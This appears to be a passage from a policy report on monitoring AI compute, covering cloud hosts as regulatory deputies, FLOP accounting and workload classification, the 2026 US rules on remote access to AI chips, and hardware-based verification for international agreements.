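Governments already run some supercomputers. A ministry that ran the data centre could learn more than a private host only if it gave its users less control.

### What encrypted computing hides

Hosts increasingly sell *confidential computing*, which makes it technically hard for them to see a customer's code and data, where before they only promised not to look. The processor sets aside a protected area, the trusted execution environment, and encrypts whatever leaves it. Before sending any data, the customer requests a signed statement of what software the processor has loaded. The processor signs with a key built into the chip, so the host cannot forge the statement. If the software is as expected, the customer sends its code and data encrypted, and only the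 protected area can decrypt them. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, and so do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel.

Under confidential computing, the host cannot read the code, the training data or the model's parameters. It still knows who the customer is, how many chips they have and for how long, and how much power and network capacity they use. The loss matters most after something has gone wrong, when a court might order the host to produce the customer's code. The host can do this with an ordinary virtual machine, but under confidential computing it has nothing readable to hand over. Heim and colleagues count this as an advantage, because foreign customers would otherwise have to worry about what the host's government might demand.

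The same feature could also help a regulator, because a customer could have the processor sign a statement that it ran a particular safety test, or that it did not train on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use. A regulator would also have to request the proof before the job began, since the software that produces it has to run alongside the work.

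### Hosts as deputies of the regulator

Governments already require banks and airlines to keep records, check identities and turn some customers away. Heim and colleagues want cloud hosts to do the same for AI, and they divide the work into four roles.

As a *securer*, a host protects its customers' models from theft. Current practice is judged good enough against opportunists but almost certainly too weak against hackers who work for a state. As a *record-keeper*, the host stores who used which chips and when, and gives these records to the government when the law requires it. As a *verifier*, it checks what customers claim about themselves and their jobs. As an *enforcer*, it withholds chips, for instance from a developer who has not told the government about a large training run. It could also slow down a suspicious job while somebody investigates.

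Most of this needs little new equipment. The study drew on six interviews with hosts between October 2023 and February 2024, and on the privacy policies of companies such as Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and found that hosts already collect customer details, billing records, and data on power use and network traffic. Hosts can also close an account easily. It is harder to block one dangerous model while the customer's other work continues, because the host would have to look at code or data to know which model was running.

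Whether hosts play these roles depends on the law. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that American hosts had no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the government. It thought hosts probably knew something about their largest customers, but considered this informal awareness insufficient.

A more basic difficulty is that the proposal works best when the host and the developer are different companies. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI mostly use their parent companies' chips, and Epoch AI estimates that these three account for about half of the five leading developers' computing power. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a company that hosts its own AI developer has a strong incentive to report falsely on itself, and that a host with a large investment in its customer has a similar one. They propose licensing hosts, protecting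 whistleblowers and, if necessary, inspecting companies directly. A regulator would therefore still have to inspect the owners of roughly half of the leading developers' chips.

### Finding out who the customer is

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out steps for chip exporters to check a buyer's identity, and a cloud host could use the same steps. The exporter first collects the buyer's legal name and registration number, its parent companies, directors, ultimate owners and their shares, and the planned use of the chips. It then compares the names with the government's lists of restricted buyers. Commercial software can do much of this, but how well it works depends on its database.

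For large customers, an auditor with local knowledge can also compare the declared use with what the company is known to do, and would question, for example, a biology laboratory that wanted unusually large amounts of computing power. The paper rates the identity check as medium in effectiveness and the business comparison as low. These ratings are its authors' judgement, but the reason for them is convincing: a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would explain the purchase.

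Heim and colleagues propose that hosts adopt the stricter checks banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a client's real owners. Hosts could afford this because few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. But even a perfect identity check only covers the customer at sign-up, so the host has to take measurements to learn what the customer does next.

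### Counting a customer's FLOP

The simplest thing to measure is quantity. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and *Near-Term Verification Methods* gives the formula:

FLOP used = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Peak speed is the chip's rated speed, and utilisation is the share of it that the chip actually reaches.

Suppose a customer rents 400 H100s for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) and trains with 16-bit numbers. Each chip has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, and the host measures 40% utilisation. The customer has then used 990×10^12 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 400 = 4.1×10^23 FLOP, less than half of the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 for a training run.

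A host with only billing records would not know the utilisation, so the safe assumption is 100%, which gives 1.03×10^24 FLOP, just over the limit. The customer therefore appears to be under the limit only if the host also measures utilisation. Both figures are upper bounds on the size of any single training run, because total compute doesn't show whether the customer spent the month on one large run or fifty small experiments.

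The assumptions matter just as much for bigger runs. An American executive order of 2023, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the H100's rated 16-bit speed, the formula gives about 38,000. A regulator who used the higher figure to decide which customers to check would miss some who could exceed the threshold.

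Timing is another weakness. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests that hosts report each customer's total twice a year. That is enough for the paper's intended use, which is to enforce a cap on how much a foreign customer may rent. But in less than two weeks, 1,000 H100s could complete a training run that the draft agreement forbids. The customer can copy out the finished model long before the report is due, so closing the account then achieves little. Hosts meter some of their machines by the second, so they could calculate the totals every day and act while the run is still going.

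### Why hosts would have to pool their records

If the same customer rents 400 chips from each of three hosts, each host counts 4.1×10^23 FLOP and sees nothing wrong, but the total is 1.2×10^24. Banks face the same problem when people split a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. A host can add up a customer's work across its own data centres, but it can't include work done at other hosts unless they share records.

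Seferis and Fist work out how this could be done. Each host reports large jobs to a central body, with a code in place of the customer's name. The host counts any job that exceeds a threshold for total operations, speed or network bandwidth as possible training, even if the customer has declared something else. The central body then adds up the jobs that one customer ran in sequence, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total is too high, it triggers an inspection.

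The body also checks the customer's average computing speed, so that it can act before the customer's total operations reach the limit. Seferis and Fist would set the permitted speed so low that a forbidden run would take at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a limit of 10^26 operations, the permitted speed would equal that of about 1,070 H100s running at their rated 16-bit speed.

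Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting a divided training run is probably feasible. They assume that fewer than ten hosts are large enough to matter, that identity checks work (a customer with two identities would have two codes), and that the parts of a run exchange enough data for somebody to notice. The last assumption is getting weaker. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes divided runs as significantly more feasible than before, citing INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet with one synchronisation every 38 minutes. Seferis and Fist name training with almost no communication as the one case their method would miss, though they thought it unproven for the largest models.

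The method works much better for a rule about the very largest models than for the draft agreement. Heim and colleagues point out that if the limit is just above today's biggest runs, a developer who wants a model ten times larger has to find more than ten big hosts and deceive them all. At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the developer needs only three modest hosts, and the three-year speed test would flag anybody with about 11 H100s. Far more than ten companies can supply that many. Gathering chips into fewer buildings would help because it reduces the number of hosts that have to share records.

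### Telling training from other work

A cloud host can use accounting to measure the size of a customer's work, and *workload classification* to try to identify what kind of work it is. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to stand out because they keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular traffic between machines and little to the outside world. They cited a classifier that distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy, using data from a university computing centre. They also warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer.

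Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the narrower question of whether a chip is training a model. Every second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as scientific simulation and video processing. They disguised almost half of the training runs. They then trained a program on some of the runs and had it classify others.

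The program was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of everything else. This works because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and the extra computation uses energy.

A false-alarm rate of three per cent is still high if training is rare. If 100 of a host's 10,000 jobs were training, the host would correctly flag 99 of them at these rates and wrongly flag about 300 others, so three alarms in four would be false. These rates apply to 30-second stretches, and a host that follows a job for days could probably do better. It could also do the accounting first and classify only the jobs large enough to matter. Heim and colleagues similarly recommend asking customers to declare what they are running, checking the declaration automatically, and having a person follow up the unclear cases.

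The experiments were also small. The 1,404 runs averaged less than three minutes on computers with at most eight chips, while a leading model trains for months on tens of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips easier to recognise than training on one, which is encouraging, but nobody has published such a test at full scale. Disguise also lowers accuracy. The detection rate was between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises, which were new to the program and made by people who knew how it worked.

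These results depend on the readings being genuine. That is a reasonable assumption when the customer uses a virtual machine, because the customer cannot alter the host's own layer of software. A customer who rents or owns whole machines controls all the software that reports the readings, and Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would then need tamper-resistant hardware.

An alternative is to measure the electricity from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe that senses the current in a chip's power supply to make 930 five-second recordings of seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models new to it. The method does not rely on the customer's software, so the landlord in a colocation building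 could use it.

### Small owners and customers from outside

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put small owners into what the industry calls colocation, the form of access in which the operator sees least. This move alone would give a regulator almost no information about how the chips are used.

How much more the regulator needs depends on the size of the cluster and the time that has passed. A hundred H100s running at their full 8-bit speed would take 58 days to reach the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. Until then, the operator can rule out a breach of that limit by counting chips and days. The same cluster could reach the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 14 hours. To enforce that threshold, the operator has to know what the chips are doing, and the owner would have to accept either the host's software layer or a probe on the power supply.

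The probe seems the better choice for most small owners, since they could keep their own software. Confidential computing would also partly address a hospital's worry about moving patient records off its premises, because the operator could not read them. The hospital would still be bound by any promise or law that requires the records to stay in the building.

Another question is whether to serve customers from countries outside an agreement at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, lists the benefits of leaving cloud access open to Chinese companies: the US government gains insight into what they do, American hosts keep their customers, and the government can still cut them off later. A government can also restrict remote access quickly, according to GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, while a chip that has left the country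 is much harder to get back.

A government can monitor AI developers through cloud hosts only if the hosts check their customers and pass on what they learn, and CNAS found in June 2026 that no American law required them to do so. GovAI also wants hosts to watch customers whose usage falls below the reporting threshold. A foreign developer could rent chips for many small, innocent jobs, freeing its own chips at home for a training run that would not appear in the host's records.

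Refusing outsiders may also push risky projects to hosts in places with less scrutiny. Heim and colleagues expect this to happen if one country acts alone, and they suggest that governments with control over the chip supply sell chips only to countries that supervise their hosts.

As a middle course, a host could let outsiders use finished models and managed training but not whole machines. The host would then know what it was running and could stop a single job. This would reassure its own government more than a foreign verifier, who would still want independent evidence, such as data from network taps or from rerunning samples of the work.

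### The objection from privacy

Customers have good reasons to dislike this. A developer's code is a trade secret, a hospital's data concern its patients, and governments do ask hosts for the data they hold. Heim and colleagues mention that American foreign-intelligence orders made Microsoft open at least 42,000 accounts to the government in 2022. Chinese law requires companies to help with intelligence work. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

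A cloud host can monitor customers largely without reading their code or data. The accounting formula uses chips, hours and utilisation, and the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment contain no code or data. However, Heim and colleagues concede that some technical readings could expose details of a customer's data.

They also argue that the records can stay with the host until it has reason to suspect a violation or receives a lawful request. For customers in allied countries, hosts could report to the customer's own government instead of Washington. Seferis and Fist would replace names with codes, which serves a similar purpose, but the central body would need a way to identify the party behind a code before it could send an inspector.

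Their other reply is that only a few large companies rent enough chips to train a leading model, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals. This argument holds if the limit is 10^26 operations. It is much weaker under the draft agreement's far lower limits, because the monitored customers would include universities, hospitals and small firms.

None of these replies works well for finished models. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring a training run. A power meter can show that a model is answering questions, but a person or a program has to read the requests to find out whether somebody is asking for help with a weapon.

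## The American rules of 2026 on renting AI chips to foreign customers

American export law long required a company to get a licence to ship a restricted chip to China, but not to rent the same chip to a Chinese customer over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, took this view in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On 19 November 2026 BIS brought in a rule that requires a licence for many of these rentals. It is the largest attempt so far to oversee privately owned AI chips through the companies that host them, and most of the data centres concerned are in countries where American officials have no automatic right of entry.

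The trade these rules affect was large and legal. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese host for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

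### What the November rule requires

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre serving certain customers on a large scale. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking. BIS still controls the movement of chips and regulates rentals through that control, so news summaries that describe the rule as treating remote access as an export, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), are not strictly accurate.

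The rules cover customers, wherever they operate, that have their headquarters or their ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A Malaysian subsidiary of Tencent is covered, as is a Chinese company that gets its access indirectly, for instance through a reseller in Singapore.

The scale threshold is met if these customers get more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that this computing power can be at one data centre or spread across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without the provision on linked sites, a host could put 500 chips in each of ten connected buildings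 and need no licence for any of them.

If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence at that point. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days from the rule's start, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case.

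The rules exempt commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and posts that people see online, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But a customer can switch the same chips from running recommendations to training a language model, so a host that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is computing. Hosts that rent out whole machines usually don't have this information.

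The rule also covers shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that somebody will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The rule still does not appear to cover data centres in the United States. Tan explained in May that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few means of restricting whom that company serves. A Chinese developer that loses access to chips in Malaysia could therefore try to rent them in the United States instead.

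### How many chips the threshold allows

The number of chips a host can offer these customers without a licence is 12,000,000 divided by the chip's TPP, which is its speed times the bit length. The speeds used here are Nvidia's ratings.

| Chip | Rated speed | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 trillion per second at 16 bits | 990 × 16 = 15,840 | 758 |
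| B200 | 2,250 trillion per second at 16 bits | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 15,000 trillion per second at 4 bits | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 201 |

The first row can be checked against an older rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each. At that rate, the threshold in the first row would be about 760 chips.

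Both deals that Tan describes are far above the threshold. If INF Tech's chips were as fast as B200s, they totalled about 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold.

A customer just below the threshold, with 757 H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed, could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in the draft agreement of 2025, in about 15 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than four years. BIS has in effect chosen a limit for the largest models, close to the limit of about 1,070 H100s that Seferis and Fist derived for runs of 10^26 FLOP.

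Seferis and Fist, however, would apply their limit to a customer's total across all hosts, while BIS applies its threshold to a data centre or a linked group. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected hosts, and no host would need a licence because of that customer. If the developer then used all five sites for one training run, somebody would have to decide whether the run's traffic made them "linked". Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how sites are added up as key issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

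### The conditions for selling H200s to China

Ten months earlier, BIS had made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some chips outright. Since 15 January 2026 it has reviewed exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule, published in the US government's official journal (Federal Register, 2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,840, the same as the H100, while the B200 exceeds the limit at 36,000.

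The exporter has to certify a long list of facts about the buyer. The conditions in the Federal Register include these:

- a description of the buyer's customer identity checks, which have to keep out military users and companies under US sanctions
- a list of the intended remote users who are located in, or belong to a company from, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran
- a description of physical security at the receiving site
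- where the buyer rents out the chips, an assurance that neither it nor its customers will pass the parameters of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees
- an assurance that military users will not get remote access to anything trained on the chips.

Exports of each chip to China also may not exceed half the amount sold to customers in the United States.

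On paper, BIS learns more under these rules than most governments know about chips on their own territory, including the names of users. The condition on trained models is an unusual attempt to control what the chips produce as well as the chips themselves. It is also the least credible condition, because a finished model fits on a few hard drives and several leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would treat a customer who published a model trained on rented H200s as giving it to thousands of undisclosed users.

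Before the chips leave the United States, a US-headquartered laboratory with no stake in the deal tests a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than declared. This is the only independent check, as the rules don't require a similar party to visit the Chinese data centre afterwards. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but doesn't specify one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that the policy creates ambiguity and enforcement challenges.

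The January rule also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that want to use the chips outside China. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur, although American officials could probably inspect the one in Kuala Lumpur more easily.

### Earlier attempts and the bill in Congress

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American hosts verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained very capable models, but CNAS found that this was still not a binding duty in June 2026. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that limited most countries to about 50,000 high-end chips. Approved data-centre companies would have had to notify BIS 60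 days before moving chips between countries. In *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, CSIS expected the system to let the government see more of what happened in foreign data centres and to stop most Chinese rentals there. The Trump administration halted the rule on 13 May 2025, just before companies had to comply, on the grounds that it "would have stifled American innovation" (Willkie, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The rule of November 2026 formally repeals it.

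Congress has been trying to settle the legal question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access even when there is no shipment of chips to license. Tan expects this power to cover data centres in the United States too. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Senate's version, S. 3519, was still pending when Tan wrote in May. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises hosts to prepare for more customer verification and more detailed transaction records.

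### What the government learns, and from whom

The November rule mainly helps with the third monitoring task, identifying users. A host abroad that wants to keep large Chinese customers has to apply, so BIS will know of business relationships that it might previously have discovered from press reports, such as the Wall Street Journal's on INF Tech's arrangement. The reports on shipments to the five countries also help with the first task, locating the chips.

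It does little for the fourth task. Whether a host needs a licence depends on how much computing power its customers can use, not on what they compute, except that recommender systems are exempt. The case-by-case procedure allows BIS to attach conditions to individual licences, and it could, for example, require the host to keep daily totals of each customer's FLOP. The conditions for H200s show that BIS is willing to ask about use.

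Nearly everything BIS learns about customers comes from the host or the exporter. They have to investigate each customer's direct and indirect owners, so a host that misses a Chinese parent company will tell BIS in good faith that it has no Chinese-owned customers. Tan notes that a customer can mislead an honest host with a shell company, or with a virtual private network that hides the user's location. A dishonest host can mislead BIS even more easily because it writes the records, and it has a motive to do so because the customer pays it.

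BIS can compare these statements with company registers, exporters' sales records and whatever American intelligence agencies have collected. These comparisons require staff, and Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that checking hardware shipments had already stretched BIS thin. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the AI Diffusion Rule, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich says BIS has no baseline of where all the data centres and chips are. This is a more basic problem, because an official would have great difficulty finding what to check.

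BIS also has to enforce a rule that came from elsewhere. Its own press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

Licensing gives the government little information when companies think they don't need a licence, as an episode from the previous year shows. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this duty into a new section of the regulations, and when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, exporters could no longer tell whether the duty still applied. BIS did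 not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) relayed a claim that Chinese companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of chips this way, but according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it was unclear how many had been exported. A register of chips like the one in the draft agreement would have quickly shown the number. The guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using the chips they had.

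### The Megaspeed case

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore. It has not ended in a finding, so it shows what investigators have to prove but not what the company did. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes a different suspicion, that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

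These suspicions need different evidence. If chips went to China, an inspector with Nvidia's sales records could count the machines in Megaspeed's buildings and find some missing. If Megaspeed rented its chips to Chinese companies, every machine would still be there, and the evidence would be in contracts, payment records and network logs that the company keeps. Sending the chips to China without a licence was already illegal, but in BIS's earlier view, renting them out from Singapore generally was not. The new rule includes statements that some past arrangements of this kind were already unlawful, but Morrison Foerster calls these statements contestable.

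Press reports disagree even on Megaspeed's nationality, with Stan calling it a Singapore company and Johnson a Chinese one. This matters under American rules because a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence to buy such chips since 2023, wherever its buildings are.

If BIS established a violation by a foreign host, it could refuse the host further chips, put it on a blacklist called the Entity List, or seek fines. The government could also restrict imports from a country that tolerated evasion. But BIS could not switch off the chips or close the customer's account. Most of the pressure it could apply depends on the host wanting to buy more American chips. Losing access to them is a serious threat to a growing cloud company, but a front company that already has the chips it was set up to buy has much less to lose. Its customer may also have finished training by the time BIS acts.

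### Industry's objections and the replies

Hosts complain first about cost, because they have to do the vetting and they lose the customers who fail it. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. That is a real loss, though delayed business may come back once BIS starts granting licences. The count doesn't separate delayed business from cancelled business, and it was made within three weeks of the announcement, before most hosts could have had an answer from BIS.

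Another objection, that the rentals were too small to matter, is stronger for INF Tech than for Tencent. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, the 15,000 B200s in the Tencent deal would perform 1.35 × 10^19 operations per second and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 86 days. INF Tech's chips would need a year and a half. A threshold of 334 B200s is low enough to cover both rentals, and BIS could raise it considerably and still cover Tencent's.

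Nvidia argues that foreign developers who use American chips come to depend on American technology, and that restrictions will drive them to Chinese suppliers. Supporters of controls answer that cheap access to the best chips mostly helps Chinese companies catch up with their American competitors. Chinese manufacturers currently have few AI chips to spare for export, so hosts in Malaysia or Indonesia could not easily switch to them, though switching would get easier as Chinese production grows. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the restrictions by training models at home and running the finished models in overseas data centres. American regulators would then see less of the training.

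People who value cloud access as a source of intelligence share that concern. But Tan thinks Chinese companies probably chose hosts in third countries because the US government has less power to collect intelligence there. If so, the government loses little intelligence by restricting those rentals. A rule that leaves data centres in the United States open might even move some Chinese developers there, where the government can monitor them best, though they may well refuse to go.

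Southeast Asian governments complain that American officials are deciding who may rent computers in buildings on their soil. Tan expects identity checks imposed by Washington to cost these countries revenue and cause friction. BIS cannot easily do without their help, since it needs local permission to inspect a data centre in Johor and local company registers to find out who owns the centre's customers.

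## Checking what the chips compute when the operator is not trusted

The American rules on renting out chips depend on what hosts tell the government about their customers. These statements are of little use to a foreign government, which has to suspect that the host's own government helped prepare them.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) starts from this worst case, in which the operator is a government working secretly with all of its country's companies. A verifier would then gain nothing by comparing the host's billing records with the developer's training logs, because the two companies would be working together. The chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used could not be trusted either, because the operator controls the software that reports them.

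The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the rescinded American executive order of 2023 had a similar threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, both relied on companies' self-reported figures, and neither created an independent technical way to check them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, divides the verifier's job into four questions: whether the operator did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the same chips did anything else, and whether the operator has other chips elsewhere. The search for unregistered chips addresses the last question, and the methods below mainly address the first three.

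The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions on its own. One uses security features inside the chips, another uses taps on network cables, and a third uses sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The layers are meant to verify work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, far more than the draft agreement of 2025 would allow anyone to do unmonitored.

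This table compares the technical layers with two simpler measures, limits on network traffic and resident inspectors.

| Method | Equipment on site | What the verifier receives | Who needs physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | None beyond the chip | Signed records of code, data and number of operations | Inspectors, who check samples of chips for tampering |
| Limits on traffic between chips | Devices or software on the network links | The amount of data that groups of chips exchange | Inspectors, who check that no cable bypasses the limit |
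| Network taps and re-execution | Taps on the outside cables, and a secure room with computers | Fingerprints of the traffic, and later a verdict on samples | Both sides, continuously |
| Power sensors | A probe or meter on the power supply | Current or energy use | The verifier, who installs and guards the sensors |
| Resident inspectors | Cameras and seals | Training plans and direct observation | The inspectors, permanently |

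### Features inside the chip

A chip can keep records of its own work if the operator cannot change the software that writes them. *Secure boot* makes a chip load only system software that an approved party has signed. That software can log the code and data the chip processes and sign the log, much as a processor signs its statements in confidential computing. Baker and colleagues think such software could prevent the operator from leaving a job out of the log, but it would have to recognise disguised models and data, which is an unsolved problem.

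Chips could also count their own operations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs. One scatters about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each would use up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Each circuit has an allowance of operations and disables part of the chip when the allowance runs out, unless it receives a new licence. Another design places a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything else, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The cheapest option is to reuse the H100's existing counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the operator can access them through the chip's firmware.

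Some of the necessary technology exists. According to Lawfare, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated how several parties can inspect code together before it runs on confidential material. This method could help a verifier test a declared model without seeing its parameters, but it does not reveal whether the operator has declared all its models.

A complete system is years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough data centres would have them only after another four years. On that estimate, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

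Even then, the features might not be secure. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after the chip is made. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, based on the figures in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

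Two rival states would also have to trust the factory. Researchers have shown that someone there can sabotage a chip by altering the doping of its silicon (the traces of other elements that give it its electrical properties). The circuit layout stays the same, and the change is very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore advises researchers to give low priority to developing AI chips that both sides trust.

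A chip that needs a licence to work also gives power to whoever issues the licence. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, so that one government cannot disable another's data centres.

### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

A device outside the chip can make large training runs impractical without anyone having to read the data. Machines training one model together must exchange *gradients*, the corrections to the model's parameters, after nearly every step, while machines answering users' questions don't need to.

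Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the data rates of training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, each copy of the model sends 1.34 terabytes per training step and receives the same amount. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 270 gigabytes per second in total. For inference, a group of 72 chips produces at most about 720,000 tokens per second, which is 1.4 megabytes per second at two bytes per token. A limit between these two rates would block ordinary large-scale training without affecting inference.

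Researchers tested a limit on traffic between computers, using two computers with two A100 chips each. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between them, while text, image and video generation stayed below 1 megabyte per second. Loading the model at the start exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for this step. A training method designed for slow connections cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The researchers conclude that the limit still works against this method, but they see progress in such methods as the main threat.

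The prototype used monitoring software on the operator's own machines. A verifier that does not trust the operator would want separate devices and would have to inspect the cabling. The engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype with separate network processors, so this method may be ready sooner than most.

The method would still suit the draft agreement poorly, because the chips within each group can exchange data freely. One cabinet of 72 Nvidia B200 chips running at full rated 16-bit speed could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's upper limit, in 71 days without sending any gradients to another cabinet. The method is much better suited to a ban on the very largest runs.

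### One full cycle of tapping and re-execution

A verifier needs evidence of a job's content to find out what the job was, and not only how much traffic it produced, but the operator will not hand over its customers' data or its own models. Cankaya's design therefore records fingerprints of all the traffic and later checks a small random sample of the originals inside the operator's building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardware. The paper builds partly on *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that proposed "digital perimeters" to record a cluster's traffic in this way.

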